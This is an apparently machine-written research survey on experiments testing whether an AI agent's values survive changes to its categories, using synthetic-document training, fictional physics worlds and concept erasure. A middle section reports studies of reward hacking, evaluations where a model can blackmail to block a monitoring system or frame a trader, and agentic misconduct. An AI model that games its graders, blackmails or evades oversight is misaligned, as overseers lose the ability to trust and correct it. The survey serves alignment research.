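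Tone may explain some of this result. Scores on the control questions, which were supposed to be unaffected, also rose by 0.27, so the judge model was probably reacting partly to the magazine style. The weaker resistance to delusions is harder to attribute to tone. Graham and colleagues favour an explanation based partly on persona. But a model that had begun to sort buildings and job applicants into "pure" and "compromised" would have undergone a small ontology shift, and credulity scores can't distinguish that from a change in persona.

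In the economics results, a model trained on deliberately balanced answers still ended up to the right of the original, so training on a neutral control text can also shift a model. The farm experimenter should therefore compare the four agents with an untouched copy as well as with one another.

The experimenter also cannot reliably find hidden slants just by reading the corpora. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers predicted what behaviour each of 64 datasets would induce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. A language model could therefore screen the corpora first. The experimenter could then put a few excerpts in the original model's prompt, since Graham and colleagues found that this usually revealed the direction of a shift,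 though not its full size.

### Documents about animals and nature

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents about animal welfare to strengthen a value, rather than to test whether an existing one survives. The model scored 76.8% on their 26-question test. A copy trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40.4%, but the documents contained about 27 times more relevant tokens than the question-and-answer data. In a fairer comparison, which used documents about urban density from the same pipeline, the scores were 55.7% and 44.8%. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, even though they never mentioned people.

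The documents stated a belief, that concern for welfare produces better results, and described a persona by asserting that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. They did not instruct the model to care about animals. To find out how much the persona mattered, Brazilek and Tidmarsh made one set of documents that linked compassion to AI and another that left AI out. The linked documents had a noticeably larger effect, so the farm agent's textbooks should not describe how AIs regard animals. The conflict cases should come before any other training, because ordinary instruction training later erased the documents' advantage over the questions and answers. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) also reports that helpfulness training reduces compassion for animals more than coding training does.

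Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, tried to change models' choices with facts alone. They turned research papers into 934 documents about how people, ecosystems and AI depend on one another, and excluded anything about what an AI does for people or nature. With ordinary text added, the corpus came to about 12 million tokens. Models then divided a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one, under pressure that rose to a threat of shutdown. Harmful decisions by Llama 3.3 70B fell from 70 out of 300 to none. In Phi-4, a smaller model, they fell from 52 to 6. But Phi-4's choices barely improved when it had to pick from a fixed list, so a redescription experiment should use more than one kind of test.

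Northen and Wang's control corpus is a good template for the control corpus about pumps. It matched the ecological corpus in number of documents, length, style and pattern of reasoning, but contained no living things and no harm to people's jobs or health. A model trained on it did no better on the ecological scenarios. They ran this comparison only on a smaller model, but it suggests that training on thoughtful prose about decisions does not by itself improve choices in those scenarios.

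A change of belief is the most likely explanation, since the models had learned new reasons to protect ecosystems. The documents presented nature as useful to AI, so the models may have protected ecosystems only for that use. Researchers could test this with an ecosystem that has no possible use to people or machines. The facts were also selective, because Northen and Wang kept only cases that supported the intended conclusion. A reductive textbook that emphasized reflexes and left out mother cows searching for their calves would have the opposite slant. An agent trained on it might then neglect animals because of the facts it had read about them, regardless of the textbook's wording.

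### Separating a detached persona from a redescribed world

The Bayesian explanation suggests one remedy, which is to write the training text so that affectionate vets, children's authors and worried farmers all use the reductive terms. A cold persona would then no longer predict the text well, and a model would have to learn that speakers of every temperament describe animals this way.

A persona should also appear on subjects unrelated to animals, so the experimenter could ask each agent to comfort a bereaved colleague or write a wedding toast. If the reductive agent has turned cold in these tasks too, its neglect of the calves probably has little to do with how it classifies them. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that researchers can often predict how frequently a trained persona will appear on new subjects from how frequently it appears on the training subject.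 For a more exact comparison, the experimenter could therefore train several agents on detached prose about machines and measure how much concern for animals they normally lose for a given amount of detachment. A larger loss in the reductive agent would need another explanation.

None of this shows that the agent has adopted the new categories. To test that, the experimenter should use textbooks that group things in a way ordinary language does not, for example by putting calves and octopuses together because both enter the same avoidance state. The experimenter tells the agent that a new drug calms calves and asks which other creatures it would work on. An agent that thinks in the new categories should favour octopuses more than the ordinary-words agent does, even when it answers in the voice of a kindly vet. A change of persona alone would affect the answer's tone but probably not which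 creatures the agent chose.

Measurements inside the network are less decisive, because an internal change doesn't rule out a new persona. Role-play barely changed the readings of the truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues used, but emergent misalignment, which many researchers also attribute to personas, changed them much more. A method called Open Character Training had a smaller effect, clearest in the larger model.

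Even if the agent has learned the new categories and the experimenter has ruled out a persona, training could have changed the agent's values directly. To test this, the experimenter can present the same injured calf twice, once as an animal in pain and once as an organism in an avoidance state. An agent that treats the injury only under the first description still has its old value but has not carried it over to the new category. If the agent understands both descriptions and treats the injury under neither, training may have weakened the value, and the affirming corpus is then the most useful comparison.

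## Whether an implanted belief governs what the model learns next

A model that has adopted new categories should learn differently from later training. Suppose the farm agent has read the textbooks that separate damage signals from distress. Developers then train it on hundreds of cases in which a new drug helps wounded calves that send damage signals but feel nothing. If the agent uses the new categories, it should predict that the drug will help other animals with damage signals, and make no particular prediction about distressed ones. If it still uses the single category "pain", it will probably predict that the drug will help both. This is a stricter test than asking the agent what it believes, because the agent has to use the categories to learn something new.

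In 2026, several groups used documents to change what a model believed or associated, trained it further on something else, and checked whether the documents had affected the result. Most wanted to make later training safer, and none set out to change a model's ontology.

### Learning to cheat after reading that cheating is acceptable

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, for example by deceiving users or trying to escape oversight in situations unrelated to grading. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable. The model still learns the exploit, but mostly without the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a belief implanted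 beforehand would work as well, since developers may not control every later stage of training.

They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) set in a world where researchers regard reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. One document imitates a magazine retrospective from 2035. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, then gave it eleven tests of the belief, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. The model expressed the belief much more often than the original Llama in direct questions, loosely related tasks and debates. It also judged actual examples of reward hacking more favorably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another AI's.

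The next stage was reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. The system prompt described both tricks. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training.

Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from simulated conversations in which another AI probed for misconduct. The ninth gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, and the tenth a chance to frame a human trader so that the firm would expand its AI trading. Depending on the training run, the cheating models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 if they had read the documents and between 0.25 and 0.36 if they had not. Each group had only four or five runs, but a permutation test indicates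 that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Inoculation prompting, which gave the same message as a prompt during training instead of implanting it as a belief beforehand, kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

The documents had also raised the score before any reinforcement learning, almost entirely because the blackmail measure went from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Leaving it out makes it easier to see what the cheating added:

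| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Model trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

Learning to cheat did about four times as much damage to the model that had read that cheating was acceptable. Training the same model on a repaired version of the problems raised its score only to 0.334, so reinforcement learning by itself was not the main cause. It also learned to cheat sooner than the original model, but this probably matters little, because the training barely changes a model once all its attempts succeed.

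### New associations and old ones

A second experiment had the opposite result. Jose and Stastny produced roughly 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) in which AIs that cheat on tests also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes. One was a museum label that reported an invented correlation of 0.89 across 137 models. The original Llama gave consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas about as often after learning to cheat as before, so it had no strong association between the two. The model trained on the documents gave such reasons significantly more often after it learned to cheat, but training on the documents alone did not have this effect.

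Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents at this scale can create a new association that steers later training, but can't override an existing one of comparable depth. The model presumably learned to associate cheating with bad character in pretraining, from vastly more text than the synthetic documents contain. On this account, what a model says about cheating is easier to change than the association that determines what it learns from cheating.

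The distinction is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways. The first corpus was meant to prevent something from spreading, and the second to make something spread. The first was also meant to form a new association, between cheating and helpfulness, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. Another possibility is that the model mostly learned which subjects go together and was less affected by whether the documents affirmed or denied the connection. A corpus that keeps explaining why cheating is not a sign of misalignment has to keep mentioning the two together. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents strengthened the old association, and Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models have trouble learning negated statements from documents of this kind. Documents that deny any link between cheating and consequentialism could test this explanation.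 If the model still became more consequentialist after learning to cheat, the age of the association would matter less than Jose and Stastny suppose.

The first corpus may also have described slightly the wrong behaviour. The magazine retrospective praises AIs that find loopholes and report them, whereas the model in training simply used them. The model could have believed the article and still regarded its own behaviour as misconduct. The model's approval of real examples of cheating is evidence against this, but Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better.

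They list several other limits. Their corpus was probably small compared with what a developer would use to train a model on its principles. They trained only a small set of added weights, and they used one model and one set of programming problems. Reward hacking may also be an unusual subject, because so much of the text about it connects it with misalignment.

### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had reported more encouraging results in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method first trains a model on documents about its specification, which is the developer's account of how it should behave and why, and then fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour. In one experiment, the documents linked a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values. Training the model to like those cheeses then made it more pro-American. Jose and Stastny regard this as another case of forming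 a new association.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They point out that documents about America might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. To show that the documents shaped the later training, the combined effect must be larger than the sum of the separate effects. If T is the strength of the trait, the requirement is

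T(documents and fine-tuning) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

They tested each model with documents that linked cream cheese to America and with others that linked it to affordability. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Llama scored +0.160 for America but −0.040 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo scored +0.010 for America and +0.199 for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, so some of this variation may be noise, but new associations don't seem to steer later training reliably either.

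The same formula gives 0.432 − 0.298 − 0.298 + 0.265 = 0.101 for the table of cheating models. The documents did shape what the model learned, but in the opposite direction from the one Jose and Stastny intended. So a belief can be shallow in their sense even though the documents that taught it had a large effect.

Li and colleagues also used the method to reduce misconduct by agents, such as blackmail. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues quote misalignment rates of 0.68 before the alignment training, 0.48 after fine-tuning on good examples, and 0.05 when the documents came first. They measured similar rates in the models that Li and colleagues had released. Then they replaced some of the good examples with ones that violated the specification:

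| Share of violating examples | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.65 |

With 20% violating examples, the model that had read the documents reached 0.67, about where it had started. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, deteriorated more slowly and returned to its original rate only with 80% violating examples. Li and colleagues' graph suggests more resistance than these figures do, but its curve for Qwen2.5 starts at about 0.50, which leaves it little room to rise. The paper elsewhere gives 0.05 for that condition.

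In the trading-ship experiment, 164 conflicting examples undid most of the effect of the midtraining, which suggests that a new association is not necessarily durable. Baines and colleagues had invented the charter, so the model had no old beliefs about it to fall back on. They also tested whether the documents could fill gaps in the later training. The charter had seven clauses that could decide a case, and the final training demonstrated only five. On the other two, the larger model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about it. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Removing worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions, reduced the benefit further.

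The effect also depended on the method of later training. For models that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the final stage used supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning. The weaker effect under reinforcement learning may help explain why Jose and Stastny's documents failed, but it can't fully explain it, because their consequentialist documents worked with reinforcement learning.

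### Lasting through later training and shaping it

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that documents can have a lasting effect. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. Without these documents, the model chose the misaligned of two actions in 45% of test scenarios. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios from a textbook that the documents didn't cover. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of scenarios were 9% with the documents about well-behaved AIs and 34% without any synthetic documents.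 Training on a further 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions hardly changed the models' rates.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt with some of the same documents. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about either good or bad AIs, and left a third copy without any. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues, they ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On most tests in ordinary chat, the copies trained on good and bad AIs performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the one with no documents. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests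 that the documents may simply have made alignment more salient, much as Jose and Stastny's model may have learned which subjects go together without learning how they relate.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues measured persistence with scenarios that resembled their documents, and OpenAI also found the clearest effect in such scenarios. Tice and colleagues' models were also much smaller, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning for reasoning. The amount of text may also matter. The animal-welfare documents that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used totaled only about 5 million tokens, and training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples erased their advantage.

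A disposition can also survive later training without controlling what the model learns from that training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. All the models became broadly misaligned, including those pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected better than the others. The effect of those documents had survived training on Python, which did little to encourage bad behavior, but it did not limit what the models learned from bad advice. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) reached a similar result with models trained to comply with every request. Jose and Stastny report that adding synthetic documents to chat examples based on a written constitution did not improve alignment and increased misconduct that appeared only under certain prompts.

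One experiment partly succeeded. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token with no prior associations. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave unsafely only in a special context named by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a system prompt placing it in that context, and tested it without the token. On questions unrelated to the advice, it gave misaligned answers 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents.

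This fits Jose and Stastny's distinction, since a new token has no old associations to override. But O'Brien and colleagues also labelled the harmful training with the token, which requires developers to know which stage of training contains the bad examples, a requirement Jose and Stastny were trying to avoid. The result was also fragile. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" brought misaligned answers back up to 37%. The same method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a separate set of runs, increasing the documents to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to 26%. Even documents about a context in which AIs relate everything to baking gave some protection, so part of the effect did not depend on what the documents said about safety. Ordinary inoculation prompting usually worked as well or better.

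### Testing how deep an ontology shift goes

These results create a problem for experiments on values. The farm agent might answer every question about the textbooks correctly and keep treating the distressed calf. Supporters of the robustness view would count this as a value that survived an ontology shift. But if the agent still learned new things through its old concept of pain, the shift was shallow, and its value may never have been tested against the new categories. The result would also be ambiguous if the value seemed to detach, because the textbooks might have strengthened some unintended association, as Jose and Stastny's documents apparently did, without changing the agent's categories.

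The drug training described at the start of this section could serve as a manipulation check. The experimenter would give this training to one copy of the agent that read the textbooks and one copy of an agent that read the ordinary-words version. T would be the percentage of animals with only damage signals that a copy gives the drug to, minus the percentage for animals with only distress. In an invented example, the first copy gives the drug in 90% of damage-signal cases and 30% of distress cases, so its T is 60 points. The second gives it in 90% and 80%, so its T is 10 points. If neither agent had any preference before the drug training, the 50-point difference would be the effect of the textbooks on what the agent learned.

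The drug cases should concern only what works, so that the training doesn't also teach the agent which animals matter. The conflict cases should go to a separate copy that never had the drug training. The experimenter should also repeat the textbook questions after the drug training, because it might weaken the new categories. If it did, a low score would show that the categories were fragile, but not whether the agent had been using them before the training.

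If Jose and Stastny's distinction holds, the category that groups calves with octopuses should affect later learning more easily than the split of pain into damage signals and distress. The split requires a model to break an association found in most of what it has read about injury, while the new category mainly adds one. The new category would also be a milder test of the agent's concern for animals, because the agent could keep its old concept of pain alongside it.

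## Fictional physics and new observation spaces

The retraining methods described so far can damage a model or give it a new persona. An experimenter can avoid both problems by keeping the weights fixed and changing the agent's world. The agent acts in a simulation, and the experimenter decides what things exist there, how they behave and what the agent can observe.

A renamed world has the same structure as a familiar one but new names for its objects and actions. A world with altered laws keeps the familiar names but changes how things behave. In a world with unfamiliar sensors, things may behave as usual, but the agent observes them in a form it hasn't met before. Researchers have mostly used such worlds to test reasoning, not values. Their results show how much an experimenter can expect an agent to work out.

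### Renamed worlds

In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a required arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), a test of planning in language models, includes versions of the puzzle that replace the names of objects, actions and conditions with misleading words or random strings. For a conventional planning program, the renamed puzzle is identical to the original.

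*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the rules of one version, called Mystery Blocksworld. An agent can "Attack" an object only if "Province" and "Planet" are true of it and there is "Harmony". Afterwards, the object is in "Pain" and the other three conditions are false. These are the rules for picking up a block, with the terms renamed. Province means that nothing is on top of the block, Planet means that the block is on the table, Harmony means that the hand is empty, and Pain means that the hand is holding the block.

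An earlier paper, also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports the first tests, in which models of the GPT-3 generation found the best plan for at most 8 of 600 problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings.

Newer models may do even better, but names still affect their performance. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of Blocksworld's conditions while keeping every best plan the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every condition was renamed. The model never refused, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) also reports that a language model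 trained to plan produced no valid plans in a renamed Blocksworld, because it kept giving the ordinary Blocksworld actions.

Renaming maps each new word to exactly one old category, so it is not an ontology shift, but it is a useful control for experiments on values. If an agent stops protecting an animal just because its name is now "glim", its response to a deeper change will be hard to interpret. Conversely, an agent trained to avoid causing pain might choose longer plans in Mystery Blocksworld to keep objects out of "Pain", although nothing there can suffer.

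### Worlds with altered laws

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the assumptions behind familiar tasks, for example by rotating the directions in a spatial reasoning problem. Models did substantially worse on the changed tasks, though usually better than chance. A separate comprehension check showed that GPT-4 usually understood the new assumption, so misunderstanding could not explain most of its drop in performance.

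More recent tests make the agent discover the new rules itself. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 physical laws by changing their operators and exponents. In a gravity task, for example, the agent chooses two masses and a distance, receives the resulting force, and repeats this until it is ready to submit a law. Across 324 tasks, GPT-5 found a law of the correct form 75.9% of the time. Its success rate was 90.3% for the simplest laws in isolation and 40.3% for the hardest laws embedded in a complex system.

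The newest NewtonBench results cover smaller models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes an agent track its hypotheses and the evidence for each. The software raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's success rate from 66.5% to 72.1% and Gemini-3.7-Flash's from 37.7% to 53.0%.

Most of these altered laws, like the inverse-cube law of gravity in the synthetic documents, do not require new categories. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ontology shift because some of its 22 worlds contain invisible particles, several species of particle that affect one another differently, or extra dimensions. The agent isn't told about these features and must infer them from how the visible particles move. To pass, it has to predict new trajectories accurately and explain the physics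 correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50% with five. The strongest models consistently failed where they had to discover a hidden structure.

Familiarity with real laws can also make it harder for agents to discover new ones. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built pairs of worlds, one with a real law and one with an altered version. Given four observations, nine models recovered the exact form of classic laws 58.6% of the time on average, but none ever recovered an altered classic law. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because four observations may be enough to recognise a law but not to discover one. But even when the agents could choose their own experiments, the best model recovered only 1.7% of the altered classic laws. For altered laws from recent research papers, GPT-6 Astra reached 16.7%.

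In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used everyday language to describe worlds with altered physics, then asked models to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict new cases. Models passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force produces speed instead of acceleration, and 6 of 15 in one that follows Aristotle's physics. They passed none in Decay World, which changes four areas of physics. There, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often used ordinary physics to calculate its size.

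The farm agent could slip back to its old idea of pain in the same way. When a trial contained an error, the models also missed it at least two-thirds of the time when reviewing their own work.

In all these tests, the agent knows it is supposed to find a law. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, instead put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. GPT-6 Astra discovered the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, while the other 11 models never did. Its rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues told it to look for unusual laws and gave it a clue.

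GPT-6 Astra's reports were nearly always well supported but usually incomplete. It also tended to stop after about 40 turns, even when allowed 500. An agent may therefore learn only part of a new ontology before moving on to its task.

### Good predictions from the wrong picture

An agent can predict a world accurately without understanding it. In *DiscoverPhysics*, GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted its numbers without reconsidering the kind of law. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.5 fitted a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide better than the reference law did, but recovered only the hidden law's long-term trend. On an optics problem, it recovered the whole law but predicted less accurately than the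 reference.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying physics. Its inductive bias probe repeatedly trains the model on small new datasets that fit a proposed theory, then examines the model's predictions for unseen cases. If the model has learned the theory, it should favour predictions that agree with the theory. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted them well, but it did not favour Newtonian mechanics when adapted to related tasks, such as predicting forces. The drug training for the farm agent relies on the same idea.

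### Unfamiliar sensors and codes

A new sensor can do something that a new name cannot, which is to remove any direct sign of an old category. Suppose an agent has been receiving separate readings of an animal's warmth w and movement m. The experimenter replaces them with two new readings:

r₁ = w + m and r₂ = w − m

Neither reading alone measures warmth or movement, but no information is lost, since w = (r₁ + r₂)/2. If the experimenter had only swapped the two readings, the agent would have faced another renamed world. With the mixed readings, the agent has to either work out that warmth is still a useful quantity or model the animal in terms of r₁ and r₂.

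The evidence on how well agents cope with this is mostly indirect. Yang and colleagues gave models distances in "bricks" and times in "counts", without telling them how long a count was. Only the units were unfamiliar, since the models still had named objects and ordinary coordinates. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much prior knowledge an agent receives about a physics problem. An experimenter could use similar controls to compare an agent that knows what each sensor measures with one that doesn't.

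The agent could also receive a manual for the new code, but it might not use it well. According to *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), even strong models solve fewer than 30% of the tasks in CL-bench, which require learning rules and facts from long documents and applying them. Noise would probably also be a problem, since even a noise level of 0.0001 substantially reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy in NewtonBench. An experiment on values should therefore start with noise-free readings and a simple code.

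Unfamiliar sensors could also help test whether an agent cares about an animal or about a signal that used to indicate one. Suppose the reading r₁ is usually high when an animal is in the nest, but a heater can raise it too. If the agent protects a heated nest that it knows is empty, its goal is tied to the reading.

### Keeping the blue creatures alive

An experimenter can combine these ideas to test an agent's values. Suppose the agent looks after an island with twenty creatures, ten blue and ten yellow. In the prompt, the experimenter tells it to keep the blue creatures alive because they are the last of a rare lineage. For the first thirty days, no creature changes colour. The agent learns to ration food and build barriers against floods, and the experimenter records how reliably it protects the blue creatures.

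Then the blue creatures turn yellow and the yellow ones turn blue. The agent might at first suppose that the blue creatures have died and been replaced. It can test this by tagging a few, or by teaching one where food is hidden and seeing which creature goes there later. It discovers that the creatures survive the change and that the colours mark stages of life rather than different kinds of creature.

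Now a flood threatens two burrows, and the agent has one barrier. One burrow holds a yellow creature that used to be blue, and the other holds a blue creature that used to be yellow. The designers want the agent to save the yellow one, because it belongs to the rare lineage.

An agent could pass this test by always following individuals, whatever its goal was. The experimenter therefore needs a second version, in which the prompt gives a different reason for the same instruction: a hospital needs a medicine that only blue skin produces. Each creature changes colour only once, so the yellow creature will never produce the medicine again, and the agent should save the blue one. Three simple strategies would then have these referent scores:

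| Strategy | Rare lineage | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the creatures that were blue at first | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Protect whichever creatures are blue now | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Protect what the designers meant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the scenes designed by Yang and colleagues have similar elements. In one, balls swap colours when they touch. GPT-6 Astra saw a red and a blue ball exchange colours, then change back after a second collision. This could have been a swap, or each ball might have been flipping between red and blue. The model then collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping. In the other scene, every third collision between a particular pair of balls makes both jump, whatever their current colours. An experimenter could combine the two laws and give the agent one of the balls to protect. However, GPT-6 Astra did not discover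 the full laws in any of the three more complicated scenes that Yang and colleagues derived from earlier ones.

The island has several advantages over synthetic documents. The simulator records every creature's identity, so the designers know exactly which animals they meant. The agent discovers the change from its own observations rather than from prose that might also teach it a cold persona or an opinion about what matters. Its weights stay the same, so training can't have damaged its knowledge or made its preferences less decisive. The experimenter can also run the same model on an island where colours never change, as a very close control.

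Another group of agents should learn from the prompt on the first day that colour is a phase. If they protect the wrong creatures as often as the agents that had to discover this, the change in ontology probably isn't causing the mistakes.

### A game with a twist

The agent may treat the island as a puzzle and look for the answer its author wants. A colour change is the sort of twist a puzzle might contain. Models can also find twists that aren't there. Yang and colleagues included a room with ordinary physics as a control, and their judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it, either for claiming altered laws or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. None of the rejected reports came from GPT-6 Astra. To make the island seem less like a puzzle, the experimenter could present it as routine records from a wildlife reserve, as with the tank agent's maintenance tickets.

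Agents may also fail because they lack the skill to discover the colour change. If they discovered it in only one run out of six, roughly GPT-6 Astra's success rate under free exploration, the experimenter would need about 600 runs to get 100 usable ones. Those 100 might also be unusually careful runs. Clear hints, such as a tag that stays visible throughout the change, would help.

Yu and colleagues examined one small model's failed runs on physics and chemistry problems. In about a quarter of them, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise it. An agent on the island might likewise record that a tagged blue creature has turned yellow, but keep planning as if blue creatures were a separate kind, and so save the wrong animal.

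The comprehension check should therefore require the agent to use the new category. For example, a copy of the agent could plan how to recover the hidden food by following a creature that knows where the food is. An agent that has only learned the date of the colour change could predict every creature's colour but would follow the wrong creature.

A more basic difficulty is that language models have already learned about caterpillars, tadpoles and autumn leaves. The agent may only have to apply a familiar idea, that of a life stage, to new animals. This changes how it classifies things on the island but barely changes its general ontology, and the change disappears once the agent no longer has its notes. The experimenter could invent stranger creatures, such as ones that merge in winter and divide differently in spring, but agents would probably find these harder to understand, just as they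 struggled with the hidden structures in *DiscoverPhysics*. The changes that today's agents can reliably discover may mostly be ones they already have concepts for.

### Training the goal in beforehand

Even a perfect score on the island would show only that the agent can interpret an instruction after its ontology has changed. A value learned in training, rather than given as an instruction, might still have tracked the colour.

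To test a learned value, the experimenter could first train the agent on thousands of islands where colours never change. The prompt would say only "look after the island", and the agent would earn rewards for keeping members of the rare lineage alive. Once it protected them reliably without further rewards, the experimenter would move it to an island where colours do change. The new prompt would still not mention blue creatures, so any preference between the two burrows would most likely come from the training.

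If every rewarded creature is blue, however, the training fits both "this lineage" and "anything blue". An agent that later followed the colour might be an ordinary case of goal misgeneralisation. Some training islands should therefore separate the two in terms the agent already understands. For example, a member of the lineage might be covered in yellow mud, or an ordinary yellow creature might be stained with blue berries. The agent learns from these cases that appearance can mislead, but not that colour is a phase. Before moving the agent, the experimenter should check that it chooses correctly in new, similar cases. The experimenter should also train other agents to protect whatever is naturally blue at the time, as in the medicine version.

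This training gives up part of the original advantage because it changes the weights. But it happens before the agent discovers anything, so any damage should already show in the baseline choices. The most informative comparison would be with copies that trained on equally many islands without learning to favour any creature and received the goal in the prompt. If both groups understood the colour change equally well but only the agents with the trained value followed the colour, the problem would lie in how training had attached the value, not in the agents' ability to interpret what the designers wanted.

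## Erasing and swapping concepts inside the network

The colour-changing island alters what an agent observes. An experimenter can instead keep the text the same and change the agent's activations while it reads. If the farm agent's concept of distress can be located in those activations, the experimenter can remove it or replace it with another concept's activity, without writing any textbooks.

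### Removing a concept with a projection

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a concept-erasure method that guarantees no linear classifier can detect the concept in the changed activations. A linear probe for distress would then do no better than one that gave the same answer for every calf. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE also makes the smallest average squared change of any affine erasure method, meaning one that multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

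For a concept with two values, such as "distressed" and "calm", the guarantee holds when texts of both kinds have the same average activations. Let x be the activations on one text, μ the average over all texts, δ the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. LEACE then amounts to

x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

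The fraction measures how far a text leans towards the distressed group, and the formula moves it back by that much along δ. Here is an invented example with only two activations and four texts:

| Calf in the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Calm | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Distressed | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Distressed | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |

The distressed calves average 2 higher than the calm calves on the first number and the same on the second, so δ = (2, 0). The overall average is (2, 1), and w is (2, −2). For the first distressed calf, the fraction is ½, so the formula subtracts (1, 0). After erasure, the calm and distressed calves have identical activations. Setting the first number to 2 for every calf would also have equalised the averages, but the average squared change would have been 2 instead of 1.

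Erasure is rarely this complete. Suppose three calm calves all score 0 on some activation, while three distressed ones score 1, 1 and −2. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But a distressed calf outscores a calm one in two-thirds of the pairs, and a network that squared the score could separate the groups perfectly. Later layers of a language model can compute functions like this because they are not linear.

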